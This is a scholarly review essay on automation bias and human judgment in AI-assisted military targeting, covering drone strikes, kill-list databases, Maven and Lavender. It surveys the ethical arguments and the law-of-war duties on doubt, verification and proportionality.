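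The geographer Derek Gregory has studied drone crews through the records of particular strikes, including the one in Uruzgan. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, quotes Gregory's argument that video feeds create intimacy between distant crews and the troops on the ground, while the other people in the picture remain strangers. The crews see those strangers as possible threats to the troops. Sound adds to the effect because, according to the scholar Nasser Hussain, drone operators hear a stream of talk from analysts and observers but nothing from the people they are watching.

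If this account is right, sharper video would not have saved the convoy, because the crew misread what they could already see. Newcomers should also doubt more easily. The helicopter crews who stopped firing in Uruzgan fit this pattern, although they also had a different view of the vehicles. Gregory's blog post *Those who don’t count and those who can’t count* adds that the period crews have for judging a mobile target is often very short and "frequently opaque".

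Lindsay is more hopeful about drone strikes than about raids. Remote crews work through digital records, which lawyers and superiors can review, whereas a commando unit that picks its own targets can leave almost nothing to inspect.

### What "accurate" refers to

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, works from military documents, journalism and other scholars' research. In *Situational Awareness*, Suchman (2015) examines the title term, which armed forces use for perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Military writers tend to treat situational awareness as a picture that better sensors will complete. Suchman objects that the categories people use to read the picture help create the enemy they find in it.

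Suchman cites a slide in which an engineer at the arms company Northrop Grumman wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Cameras can record movement, so analysts treat movement as activity and unusual activity as a clue to intent. But unusual movement can be innocent, as when a baker starts work at three every morning.

Suchman also separates two meanings of accuracy that advocates of these systems conflate: whether the weapon hits what its users aim at, and whether they should have aimed at it. A missile that lands within a metre of the baker's van is accurate only in the first sense. Better image recognition does not settle the second question either. To train Project Maven's first models, people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories. Testing software against such labels measures how well its output matches them. If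 people had labelled a certain kind of vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", the software's output could match their labels every time and still be wrong about who drives one.

Suchman's statistics don't fully support the argument. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 3,341 deaths in American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. It identified 52 of the dead as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children, and listed the remaining 2,565 as "other". The share who were legitimate targets could therefore be from about 2 to 78 per cent. This uncertainty undermines official claims of unprecedented precision, but it doesn't show that the strikes were imprecise. The figures also don't support Suchman's conclusion that automated analysis can only make targeting worse, because they don't compare strikes with and without it.

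### Databases and large teams

Jutta Weber, a technology researcher at Paderborn University, studies the software behind kill lists. Weber's *Find, Fix, Finish* argues that the logic of databases and data mining encourages the production of possible future targets, as with the "disposition matrix", an American list of people to capture or kill. Older databases generally require someone to decide in advance which facts to store. Newer ones accept almost anything and let analysts search for patterns later, so a person of no interest today may match a pattern they search for next year. The title of a later article, *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* (Weber 2016), sums up this tendency. Weber's more recent *A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence* examines Lavender.

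Doubts about a target are hard to act on because removing a name from a list is harder than adding one. A single tip may justify an addition, but removal requires someone to argue that a suspect is harmless and accept the blame if that proves wrong. Lindsay's task force inherited names from earlier SEAL teams, marines, intelligence agencies, militias and informants. Its headquarters also kept a "top ten", which it divided evenly among three subordinate units to avoid seeming to favour one. The list was therefore not a ranking of the most dangerous men in Anbar, although a visitor could easily have mistaken it for one.

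The sociologist Anthony King, in *Digital Targeting* (2024), treats targeting with data and AI as the work of large teams. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite King among the scholars who think such uses may matter more than autonomous weapons. If they are right, the time taken for final approval is a poor measure of scrutiny. An officer might reasonably approve a target in 20 seconds if colleagues had spent two days trying to disprove it. But those two days add no scrutiny if each colleague assumes that another has checked the target.

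### How a few seconds become normal

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, asks how armies come to regard very little human control as enough. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) draws on American and British military documents and existing research, including Bode's earlier work with Tom Watts on air defence.

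In some air-defence systems, the operator has only seconds to authorise fire, which is too short to examine a target, so he or she relies on the machine's classification. The army trains people to work this way and calls it human control. If no outside rule sets a higher standard, repeated practice becomes the standard by which people judge the next system. The operator may end up "ornamental", in Bode's word, but still take the blame when something goes wrong. M. C. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone.

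Bode also argues that giving a task to a machine changes the tasks left to people, so armies cannot simply give machines what they do well and leave the rest to people. An operator who no longer searches the sky, for example, has to stay alert while watching software do it. Bode therefore describes agency, the ability to choose and act, as "distributed" between people and machines. Bode suggests that a larger role for machines may be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination. This is hard to reconcile with Suchman's argument, since the processing may already have sorted people into suspects and others.

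The claim that standards have fallen needs evidence from different periods, which the brief does not include. Air-defence crews had only seconds to decide long before machine learning, because missiles are fast. Stronger evidence would be an army that accepts a few seconds of review when the threat does not require a fast decision. The disputed 20-second approvals in Gaza would be an example, because a man at home with his family does not have to be targeted within seconds.

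### Interviews from 2025 and 2026

Klaudia Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and describes AI adoption as slow and experimental, with models constantly modified and retrained. This "tinkering" fixes particular problems, but it also accustoms users to uncertainty, because there is always another update that is supposed to improve the system. Armed forces also use confidence scores to increase users' trust in the output. This differs from aiming for calibrated trust, where some scores should make users trust the output less.

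Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers work alongside commanders, and that armies usually cannot test updated systems adequately. This makes it harder for an officer to learn when to doubt the software. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and an update raises this to 10 per cent. An officer who learns the outcome of 40 cases before the next update would see about four errors instead of two. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the engineers would change the software again before the officer had good reason to trust it less.

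Klonowska argued in the Asser Institute's *The calls for 'human judgement' in AI warfare are not matched* (2025) that military developments do not match the calls for human judgment. *Making a Combatant* (2026), a conference paper on the version of Maven that Palantir supplies to NATO, argues that part of the problem arises before the officer decides, when such platforms turn data into designations of "combatant" or "civilian", which are legal judgments.

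### Two explanations of the same mistake

Together, these studies describe how the baker could be killed without anyone being especially careless. A unit looking for rockets asks an informant about them, and he names the baker's van. The report has a field for suspected weapons but none for the informant's quarrel with the baker. An analyst copies the report into a database without its source. Another analyst finds the entry and requests a drone. After six hours of filming, the van has a codename, a folder and a slide. A junior analyst then notices the bread trays, but objecting would mean telling a superior, minutes before the strike, that everyone has wasted the day. The commander approves the strike based on the slide, which doesn't mention the trays.

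The psychological view treats bias as an error inside one operator. Few psychologists hold this view in a pure form, but most experiments test one person at a time. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change | If the error is in one operator's judgment | If the organisation produces the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Train the approving officer to look for the machine's errors | The officer catches more of them | Little changes, because the contrary evidence never reaches the officer |
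| Ask staff in private about a wrong target before the strike | Those who went along with it believe in it | Some doubt it but have said nothing |
| Replace the software with human analysts | Fewer wrong approvals | Similar mistakes continue |
| Let a junior analyst halt a strike without penalty | Little changes | More wrong targets stop there |

The existing evidence supports both views. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after training, but they had an accurate gauge to consult. Lindsay's task force and the drone crews in Uruzgan formed beliefs on weak grounds without AI recommendations, as the organisational view predicts.

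A calculation with invented figures shows how unnoticed mistakes and unspoken or ignored doubts can combine. Suppose six people handle a wrong target, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the mistake. If anyone who noticed always spoke up and was heeded, the group would stop 88 per cent of wrong targets. If only a quarter of those who noticed spoke up and were heeded, it would stop 37 per cent. Better training might help people notice more mistakes, but even if all six noticed every one, 18 per cent of wrong targets would still get through at that rate. The calculation assumes that the six act independently. If they all fear the same commander, they are likely to stay silent together, and more mistakes will get through.

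### Objections to the organisational account

Much of this research depends on failures that became public. Suchman lists seven accounts and analyses of the Uruzgan strike by six writers, including herself and Gregory. A freedom of information request made the transcript of the crews' conversations public, and few other strikes have a comparable public record. The writers' shared conclusions therefore rest partly on a single event. Like official inquiries, their work tends to miss cases in which a crew's doubts prevented a strike.

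Researchers struggle to get access even to current systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues worked from published sources and discussions at meetings, and note that the precise role of AI in a particular attack is hard to identify without privileged access. Lindsay had such access but had to omit operational details and could not record conversations as an ethnographer normally would. Interviews let researchers study more units, but officers may describe the procedure they were taught instead of what they do when busy.

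Claims that use terms such as "distributed agency" are also hard to test. Bode places practices on a spectrum between human and machine agency, but gives no way to measure a practice's position. A theory that blames the organisation can also explain any outcome after the fact, because researchers can attribute a strike to the institution suppressing doubt and a decision not to strike to the institution allowing it. *Kill Chain*, an essay on the Minab strike, blames "automated bureaucratic machinery", which fits the known facts but does not identify which change would have saved the school.

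An army could test the narrower claim about the risk of speaking up by putting a bakery on the target list in an exercise and varying whether the analysts report to their own commander or to an outside officer. Researchers would then ask each participant in private what they had noticed and compare the answers with what they had said over the radio.

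## Philosophical arguments about doubt, deference and moral agency

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a white van only because the software recommended it, and the van turns out to be carrying rockets. An experimenter would score the approval as correct, and nobody would open an inquiry. Some writers on ethics think the officer still failed at something, or that the software made it impossible to succeed. They disagree about what the failure is, and most of their arguments depend partly on factual claims about how people behave.

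### What a single score leaves out

Amoore (2019), in *Doubt and the Algorithm*, argues that machine learning makes even very doubtful events look fit to act on. An earlier manuscript, *Doubtful Algorithms*, describes how this happens. A model learns from labelled examples or from patterns in raw data, and its designers then adjust it until the results look useful. One designer of border-control software told Amoore that he "plays with" his neural networks. He took his model to border officers to compare its output with the results they wanted. A small change in the model's internal weights could change a decision about a traveller. But the final output is a single number between 0 and 1, which shows none of this trial and error. Amoore concludes that the human in the loop is "an impossible figure" who can never engage with all the doubts inside the calculation.

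The description is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. Nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of weights, and the officer reviewing the van does not need to. It would help the officer to know that the van scored 0.87, that someone lowered the cut-off to 0.80 last week, and that the training images came from another country. A display could show all three. People also reduce many misgivings to a yes or a no.

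Amoore's main example supports the same conclusion. NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked engineers to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The estimates were 1 in 25 for the seals and 1 in 200 for the engines. Amoore thinks the exercise dramatised a risk that nobody could calculate. But if these are the chances that each part would destroy the shuttle, and the parts fail independently, they combine to about 1 in 22, which is also a single number and should have stopped the launch. NASA's figure misled people because it left out the engineers' doubts. The combined estimate also fits the 24 earlier flights without a disaster, which would have had about a one in three chance at that rate.

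It is harder to answer Amoore's further point that developers use a model's mistakes to tune the next version, so critics who report errors end up helping to improve it. Anyone who thinks software should never rank people as targets needs an argument that does not depend on the software making errors.

### Deferring against the evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues object to what they call strong automation bias, as when an officer sees the bread trays and approves the strike anyway. They argue that an army keeps a person in the loop to weigh the reasons for and against killing these particular people and to be able to justify the decision. The trays are one such reason. An officer who approves the strike because the software is usually right can offer only a reason about the software, and so has not done that job. Jovchevski and colleagues find this more troubling than the same mistake by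 an autonomous weapon to which someone had openly delegated the decision.

If this argument is sound, it applies even when the software is correct. The officer's reasoning would be no better if there were rockets hidden under the trays. But the paper also identifies excessive trust partly by whether people who followed the machine got the wrong answer, so its test for the bias would miss some of the cases that are wrong according to its moral argument.

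The paper also argues that such deference damages the operator's autonomy. For example, a radiologist might see ragged edges on a lung nodule in a patient with a long history of smoking and think the nodule is probably not benign, but discharge the patient because the software disagrees. The radiologist would be acting against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument does not cover people who are unsure of themselves and sincerely think the machine is better. They make the weaker claim that if these people keep following the machine as its errors pile up, they may have stopped revising their beliefs. They add that employers can wear down staff's confidence by making them justify every departure from the machine's advice, though this is mainly a complaint about the employer.

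The argument's weak step is its contrast between reasons about the case and reasons about the software. If the software was right about 95 of 100 similar vans, that is evidence about this van too. A track record stops being a good reason when the new case is unlike the earlier ones. In the paper's example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but accepts the software's high-risk rating because it has usually been accurate. The officer knows that the software learned from data with few such applicants, so its general accuracy is a poor guide here. A military officer who trusts software in a crowded town because it worked in the desert makes the same mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check.

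They also cite evidence that people follow machines against their own judgment. In one experiment, participants saw another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very likely to opt out, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when an AI recommended it. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

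### When overriding the software helps

Suppose the software is right about 90 per cent of vans and the officer, judging alone, is right about 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, the software is right in 79 per cent of their disagreements, so an officer who knows nothing else should defer to the software. But the 70 per cent is the officer's accuracy across vans in general, and it is a poor guide to the officer's accuracy when bread trays are visible through a van's open door.

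Now suppose the software recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The table compares five reviewers. A mistake is either approving a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. In the last column, a wrong approval counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Mistakes | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
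| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 180 | 990 |
| Rejects on weak evidence | 40 | 90 | 150 | 690 |
| Rejects on good evidence | 60 | 36 | 76 | 436 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

An officer with good evidence makes fewer mistakes than one who approves everything. An officer who doubts at random makes more, because nine out of ten rejections are wrong. An officer with weak evidence makes 50 more mistakes but reduces the weighted harm by almost a third, so whether this officer's doubt does any good depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the rejections are correct. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, one correct rejection in 11 is enough to offset the wrong ones.

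The random reviewer barely passes that lower test, but this doesn't justify doubting at random. An army that weighs wrong strikes so heavily would do better to reject all 1,000 recommendations, unless it can tell the good ones from the bad.

Experts can also be poor judges of when to defer to AI. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathologists made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 67 cases they abandoned their own estimate for the AI's, and this switch improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. The figures do not show whether the pathologists should have deferred more often in the other cases.

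### Feeling less responsible

Even an operator who follows good advice may stop feeling responsible for the result. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues that an interface can become a moral buffer, a psychological distance between its users and the harm they do, partly because people more readily hurt those they cannot see. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, participants thought they were giving someone electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 per cent when the person was out of sight and contact.

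People also treat computers as agents. Pilots ask of their automation, "Why did it do that?", and in a study of 29 computer science students, participants held computers at least partly responsible for errors. APACHE is a hospital system that estimates when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant it for consultation, but Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. Cummings also criticises a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

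Much of this evidence concerns distance, but the operator of a remote weapon is far from the target with or without an AI recommendation. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of technologies, including artillery and strategic bombing, that moved soldiers away from the people they killed, and calls much of the anxiety about AI misplaced. Milgram's participants were also obeying a person, so his results may apply more to obeying commanders than to following software. To isolate the effect of a recommendation, researchers would have to compare operators at the same distance who did and did not receive one.

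A moral buffer affects how responsible operators feel, whereas a responsibility gap is a situation in which no one can fairly be blamed. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people feel less responsible in groups. Armies that respond to mistakes by requiring another signature may therefore strengthen the moral buffer.

### Losing the skill to object

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire moral skill as they acquire a craft, by practising and learning from mistakes. If machines make the decisions about force, soldiers lose that practice over their careers. Supervisors need experience of making such decisions to know when to overrule them, so an army that automates the decisions and keeps people to supervise may eventually have no one qualified to do so. Vallor thinks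 this loss would matter even if machines decided better, because moral skill helps to separate soldiers from mercenaries and criminals.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, replies that people also learn right and wrong outside war. One of Vallor's own examples is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism. Hovd also argues that if only war could teach military virtue, civilians would have no standing to oversee an army. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what the institution can do.

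Hovd is persuasive about conscience, but less so about expertise. Anyone can understand that killing a baker is wrong, but it takes practice to recognise that the van belongs to a baker, or that three reports came from one informant. Officers who have never built a target file may not know where such files go wrong. But practice teaches little without feedback, and armies often provided little feedback before AI. The task force in Anbar, for example, could hardly learn how often it had raided the wrong man.

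Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question and suggests using AI to give soldiers feedback on their decisions. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) develops the idea that technology could improve moral skills, though market and cultural forces do not currently favour this. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) identifies another route to deskilling, in which soldiers learn to reason about ethics in terms of speed and optimisation. More practice would not help with that, since soldiers would be practising the same flawed reasoning.

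### Killing by routine

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that orderly killing has dangers of its own. They use three processes described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to a higher authority. Routinisation breaks the work into steps, so that the question seldom comes up. Dehumanisation reduces victims to members of a category. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for treating almost anyone as an enemy. In the American drone programme, standards slipped as strikes became routine, and Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

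Renic and Schwarz write about autonomous weapons, where the machine's apparent superiority becomes another source of authority. Their argument also applies to decision support if approval becomes routine. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) quotes a description of Maven in which a person may have to approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

Renic and Schwarz chose historical cases that ended badly, so their history does not show that routine itself was the cause. The body count, for example, was dangerous because it rewarded killing. Routines also restrain armies, such as when staff must check a list of protected buildings before a strike, and Renic and Schwarz accept that the law of war exists partly because individual judgment was not enough. They also acknowledge many accounts of drone crews who felt close to the people they watched and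 suffered psychological strain, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that operators are simply numbed.

Their opponents argue that human judgment is too flawed to be worth protecting. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Schwarz and Renic are replying, writes that in obeying the law of war "humans are the problem, not the solution". He lists overconfidence, stereotyping and other biases that training does little to cure. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the most compelling version of the case, which is that soldiers are unreliable and often commit war crimes. In a passage quoted in Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), the writer Paul Scharre summarises Arkin's view that machines would not seek revenge or get angry or scared. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the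 civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan.

This is a serious argument for machines, but it only partly supports decision-support software, which leaves the frightened or vengeful person in charge. The software might restrain that person by advising against an attack, or it might give someone who wants revenge a long list of targets. Training labels can also introduce prejudice, which a machine will apply even though it feels no fear or desire for revenge.

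Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller compares real soldiers with ideal machines. One of Heller's accuracy figures, nearly 95 per cent, came from a promotional video for a weapon detector meant for places such as shopping malls. That is a good reason to demand better tests, but better machines could eventually pass them. Their deeper objection is that no machine, however accurate, can understand what it means to kill someone. Heller answers that a ban on these grounds would apply even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. Tests cannot settle this disagreement, but it is less stark for decision support, where a person can use the machine's accuracy and still take responsibility for judging the case.

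### Questions and contrary evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues want to slow down deference with reflection machines and defeaters. A reflection machine shows the officer questions without recommending an answer, such as why the software flagged the van, what else could explain the pattern, and what information is missing. A defeater gives a specific reason to doubt. An undercutting defeater, such as a note on the age of the warehouse entry, challenges the data. A rebutting defeater, such as a record that the van makes deliveries for a bakery, offers evidence for a different conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias.

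Both tools need time, so they would be little use to a Patriot crew with a minute to decide whether to fire. Officers may also learn to click through the questions, and too many warnings could overwhelm them. Jovchevski and colleagues admit these problems and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written. They describe early work on reflection tools in medicine and public safety, but report no trial of either tool in targeting.

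The override example suggests that a trial should measure whether a defeater is useful, meaning that it appears more often beside wrong recommendations than right ones. If it appears equally often beside both, it can only encourage random doubt. The word "Verify" in Skitka's simulator had this flaw. A warning that appears mostly beside wrong recommendations can still fail. Before the Minab strike, commanders who had a deadline reportedly bypassed alerts that were in effect undercutting defeaters.

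### If automation bias is rare

Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. Their own trainees did not seem to, and other experiments have found soldiers wary of a machine's advice. If that is typical, some of the arguments matter much less.

If automation bias were rare, the argument about deference would weaken the most, because few officers would be following a machine against the evidence, though doing so might still be wrong. Vallor's argument depends less on bias than on whether officers do the analysis themselves. Officers who distrust the software will keep their skills if they redo its analysis, but may lose them if they have no time to. Cummings's moral buffer could also exist without bias, since an operator might doubt the machine's accuracy and still feel that the decision belonged to someone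 else.

Amoore's argument hardly depends on the operator's psychology. Even a very suspicious officer cannot question a target that the software left off the list, or a cut-off that nobody told them about. Renic and Schwarz refer to automation bias, but orders and quotas can make killing routine even without it.

Widespread distrust would also strengthen the case for deference. If the software is more accurate than the officers who use it, those who reject its advice out of general suspicion are much like the reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random.

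## What the law of war demands of an attacker in doubt

The law of war neither requires attackers to distrust software nor forbids them to rely on it. A lawyer reviewing a strike asks what the attackers knew about the particular target, what else they could have found out, and how they dealt with any remaining doubt.

### The rules and the states they bind

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of doubt covers both people and objects. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is being used to contribute to military action must presume that it is not.

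Article 57 adds duties of precaution for those who plan or approve an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Without the duty to verify, a careless officer could escape the rule of doubt, since someone who never opens the video of the van may feel no doubt.

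More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law still binds them because states generally follow it and accept it as law. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the duty to verify is part of customary law.

The United States long held that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, a position stated in earlier editions of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. The department dropped this position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An American officer who knows nothing about a van therefore may not attack it. But the manual does not specify how strong the information has to be, which leaves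 open whether a red icon marking the van as hostile would be enough.

### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol, read literally, forbids an attack if there is any doubt. Few attacks would pass that test, and states do not apply it. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a different test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

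Some lawyers favour a sliding scale, where the certainty required depends on the stakes. A soldier could fire at a van speeding towards a checkpoint on weaker evidence than an officer would need to bomb one parked behind a warehouse. This fits how people think about risk, but it lets an army argue for a lower standard whenever it considers a target important.

None of these tests includes a percentage, but the choice of one would greatly affect who could be attacked. In the earlier example of a city with 2,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians, the strict cut-off flagged 1,200 fighters and 980 civilians. If "more likely than not" were enough, an army could attack all 2,180 flagged people based on the flag alone, because 55 per cent of them are fighters. If the law required 90 per cent certainty, a flag would not be enough at any of the three cut-offs, even after the human review.

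Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score could not replace the legal test. The score reflects only the data the software used, whereas the test covers everything the attacker knows or could feasibly learn. If the score is 0.95 but the officer can see bread trays, the officer has to take the trays into account. A score can still give an officer reason to doubt, for instance if the display shows a 7 per cent chance that the van is an ambulance.

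Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel breached the rules on distinction and proportionality by using Lavender despite its reported error rate of about 10 per cent. In doing so, they argue, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it may not lawfully attack. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects.

Virtual certainty of some error cannot by itself make a campaign unlawful, or nearly every large campaign would be. An army that makes 1,000 strikes and identifies 99 per cent of its targets correctly can expect to hit ten wrong ones, and has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no mistake. But an army that knows one in ten of its identifications is wrong, and omits a feasible check that would catch many of the errors, fails in its duty of precaution. It would fail in that duty even if its error rate were much lower. Whether Israel did this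 depends on the disputed testimony about how officers checked the targets.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attacker's decisions by the standard of the reasonable military commander, which is what a trained and competent commander, acting in good faith, would have decided in the same circumstances with the same information. The standard is especially important for proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. Civilian lives and military advantage can't be measured in a common unit, so applying the rule requires judgment.

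Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the speed and volume of AI-assisted targeting weaken commanders' judgment of proportionality. The commander who approves a strike may anchor on the software's early estimate of civilian deaths, and long target lists can lead staff to skip validation. Commanders may also lose practice in weighing strikes, or assume that the software has already considered everything relevant.

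Dorsey sees this as part of a longer trend towards deciding by numbers. Several armies have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer can approve a strike without asking a superior. The cutoff does not determine whether a strike is lawful, but Dorsey fears that in practice people start to treat strikes below it as acceptable without weighing them.

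Much of this argument holds even though soldiers distrusted AI in the experiments, because a sceptical commander with 80 targets an hour also has too little time to weigh them. But software can display a range of estimates and the reasons for it, so Dorsey goes too far in claiming that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Numerical limits can also protect civilians by forcing junior officers to refer dangerous strikes to their superiors. In Gaza, the more serious problems were the high limit commanders set and officers' poor estimates of how many people were inside a target.

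Dorsey's argument helps expose a weakness in the standard. It judges commanders on the information they had, and software increasingly selects that information. A commander who never learned of a contrary report may have acted reasonably even if the strike was a terrible mistake. The standard also compares commanders with other competent commanders, which protects civilians less if they have all learned to approve targets in seconds. A court could still find the common practice unreasonable, but few targeting decisions reach a court.

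Time pressure is a legitimate part of the legal assessment, because "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent for a Patriot crew facing an apparent missile, which cannot have another ten minutes. It was induced in the testimony from Gaza, where superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice described there failed the duty of precaution. If an army could excuse a missing check by pointing to its own quota, it could lower its legal duties by raising the quota. Some self-imposed deadlines can be justified, however. Surprise at the start of a war may have great military value, and a commander may have to act before every question has an answer.

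### Whether the Minab strike was lawful

The school in Minab was a civilian object, regardless of its label in the American database. Just Security argues that striking it therefore violated the rule of distinction on its face. It adds that American practice allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, so the dispute is about whether the belief was reasonable.

The Protocol lists schools among the objects that attackers must presume to be civilian when in doubt. The presumption could do little to protect this school, because staff who relied on the database thought it was part of a base. Military lawyers take part in American targeting at each level of command, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated database entry would not have revealed the error either.

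The case against the United States is strongest on the duty to verify. The site was fixed, and satellite images showed that it had changed years earlier. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) adds that journalists identified the school from public sources, so it is hard to believe that the military could not. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement on the first reported findings, concludes that American forces failed to take all feasible precautions, and that this was a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school.

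The military had more than 1,000 sites to check, while the journalists knew which building to look at, but this difference is a weak defence. If comparing each site with a recent image and a public map took 15 minutes, 1,000 sites would take one analyst 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. A military planning a major war could have found that time.

CNN's later report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, if accurate, further weakens the defence. A warning gives commanders a specific reason to look again, so a belief formed by ignoring it is less likely to be reasonable. Staff also reportedly relied on Maven, and Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify extends to the reliability of the software that processes the intelligence. On this view, staff who expected Maven to flag old records had to find out whether it did. This seems a modest extension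 of the existing duty, since commanders already have to assess how reliable their human sources are. It would be less reasonable to demand that each officer understand how a model works internally, and an army could meet most of the duty by testing the software and telling its users what it does not check.

The later missiles raise the issue of the duty to cancel an attack. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit, or whether staff had programmed all three in advance. If the missiles arrived too close together for anyone to intervene, the law could not have required a cancellation between them, and the failure lies in the planning. Criminal liability is a separate question with a higher threshold.

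### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany raise another concern, which better verification would not remove. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never obliges an army to attack all of them. Armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. Shereshevsky and Shany call this the principle of restraint. By producing targets faster, decision-support systems remove one of the limits that kept destruction well below the legal maximum.

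Suppose that each lawful strike kills one civilian on average and that every strike is proportionate. An army that finds and attacks 100 targets a year kills 100 civilians, while one that attacks 50 a day kills 18,250 a year. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so the second army may have complied with the rule throughout. A reviewer who rejected every wrong target would not prevent these deaths.

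As one response, Shereshevsky and Shany explore a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision support. The law could presume such a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Or it could permit these strikes only against high-value targets, which would rule out using software to find thousands of junior fighters to bomb in their homes.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would struggle to define a high-value target, and that an enemy who knew the threshold might put more fighters among civilians to stay above it. Dorsey's objection to numbers also applies to fixed thresholds, because commanders could start treating everything below the limit as permitted. This risk is smaller if the ordinary proportionality test still applies below the limit.

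The rule would also treat identical strikes differently depending on how the army found the target. A commander could get around the rule by having an analyst enter the software's suggestion by hand, and an army might give up a tool that improves its estimates of civilian harm. Applying the threshold to all strikes would avoid both problems, but states would probably resist that more.

### What governments have promised about automation bias

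The most direct promise is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It says that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and mitigate the risk of automation bias. It expressly covers decision-support systems, but it is not legally binding, and no one inspects whether states comply. Training is only a partial remedy, since it did not significantly reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiments.

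Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, binds the US military but covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the military must train operators in what the systems can and cannot do. The directive covers some decision support, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator. A separate planning platform such as Maven is not a weapon, so the directive does not appear to cover it.

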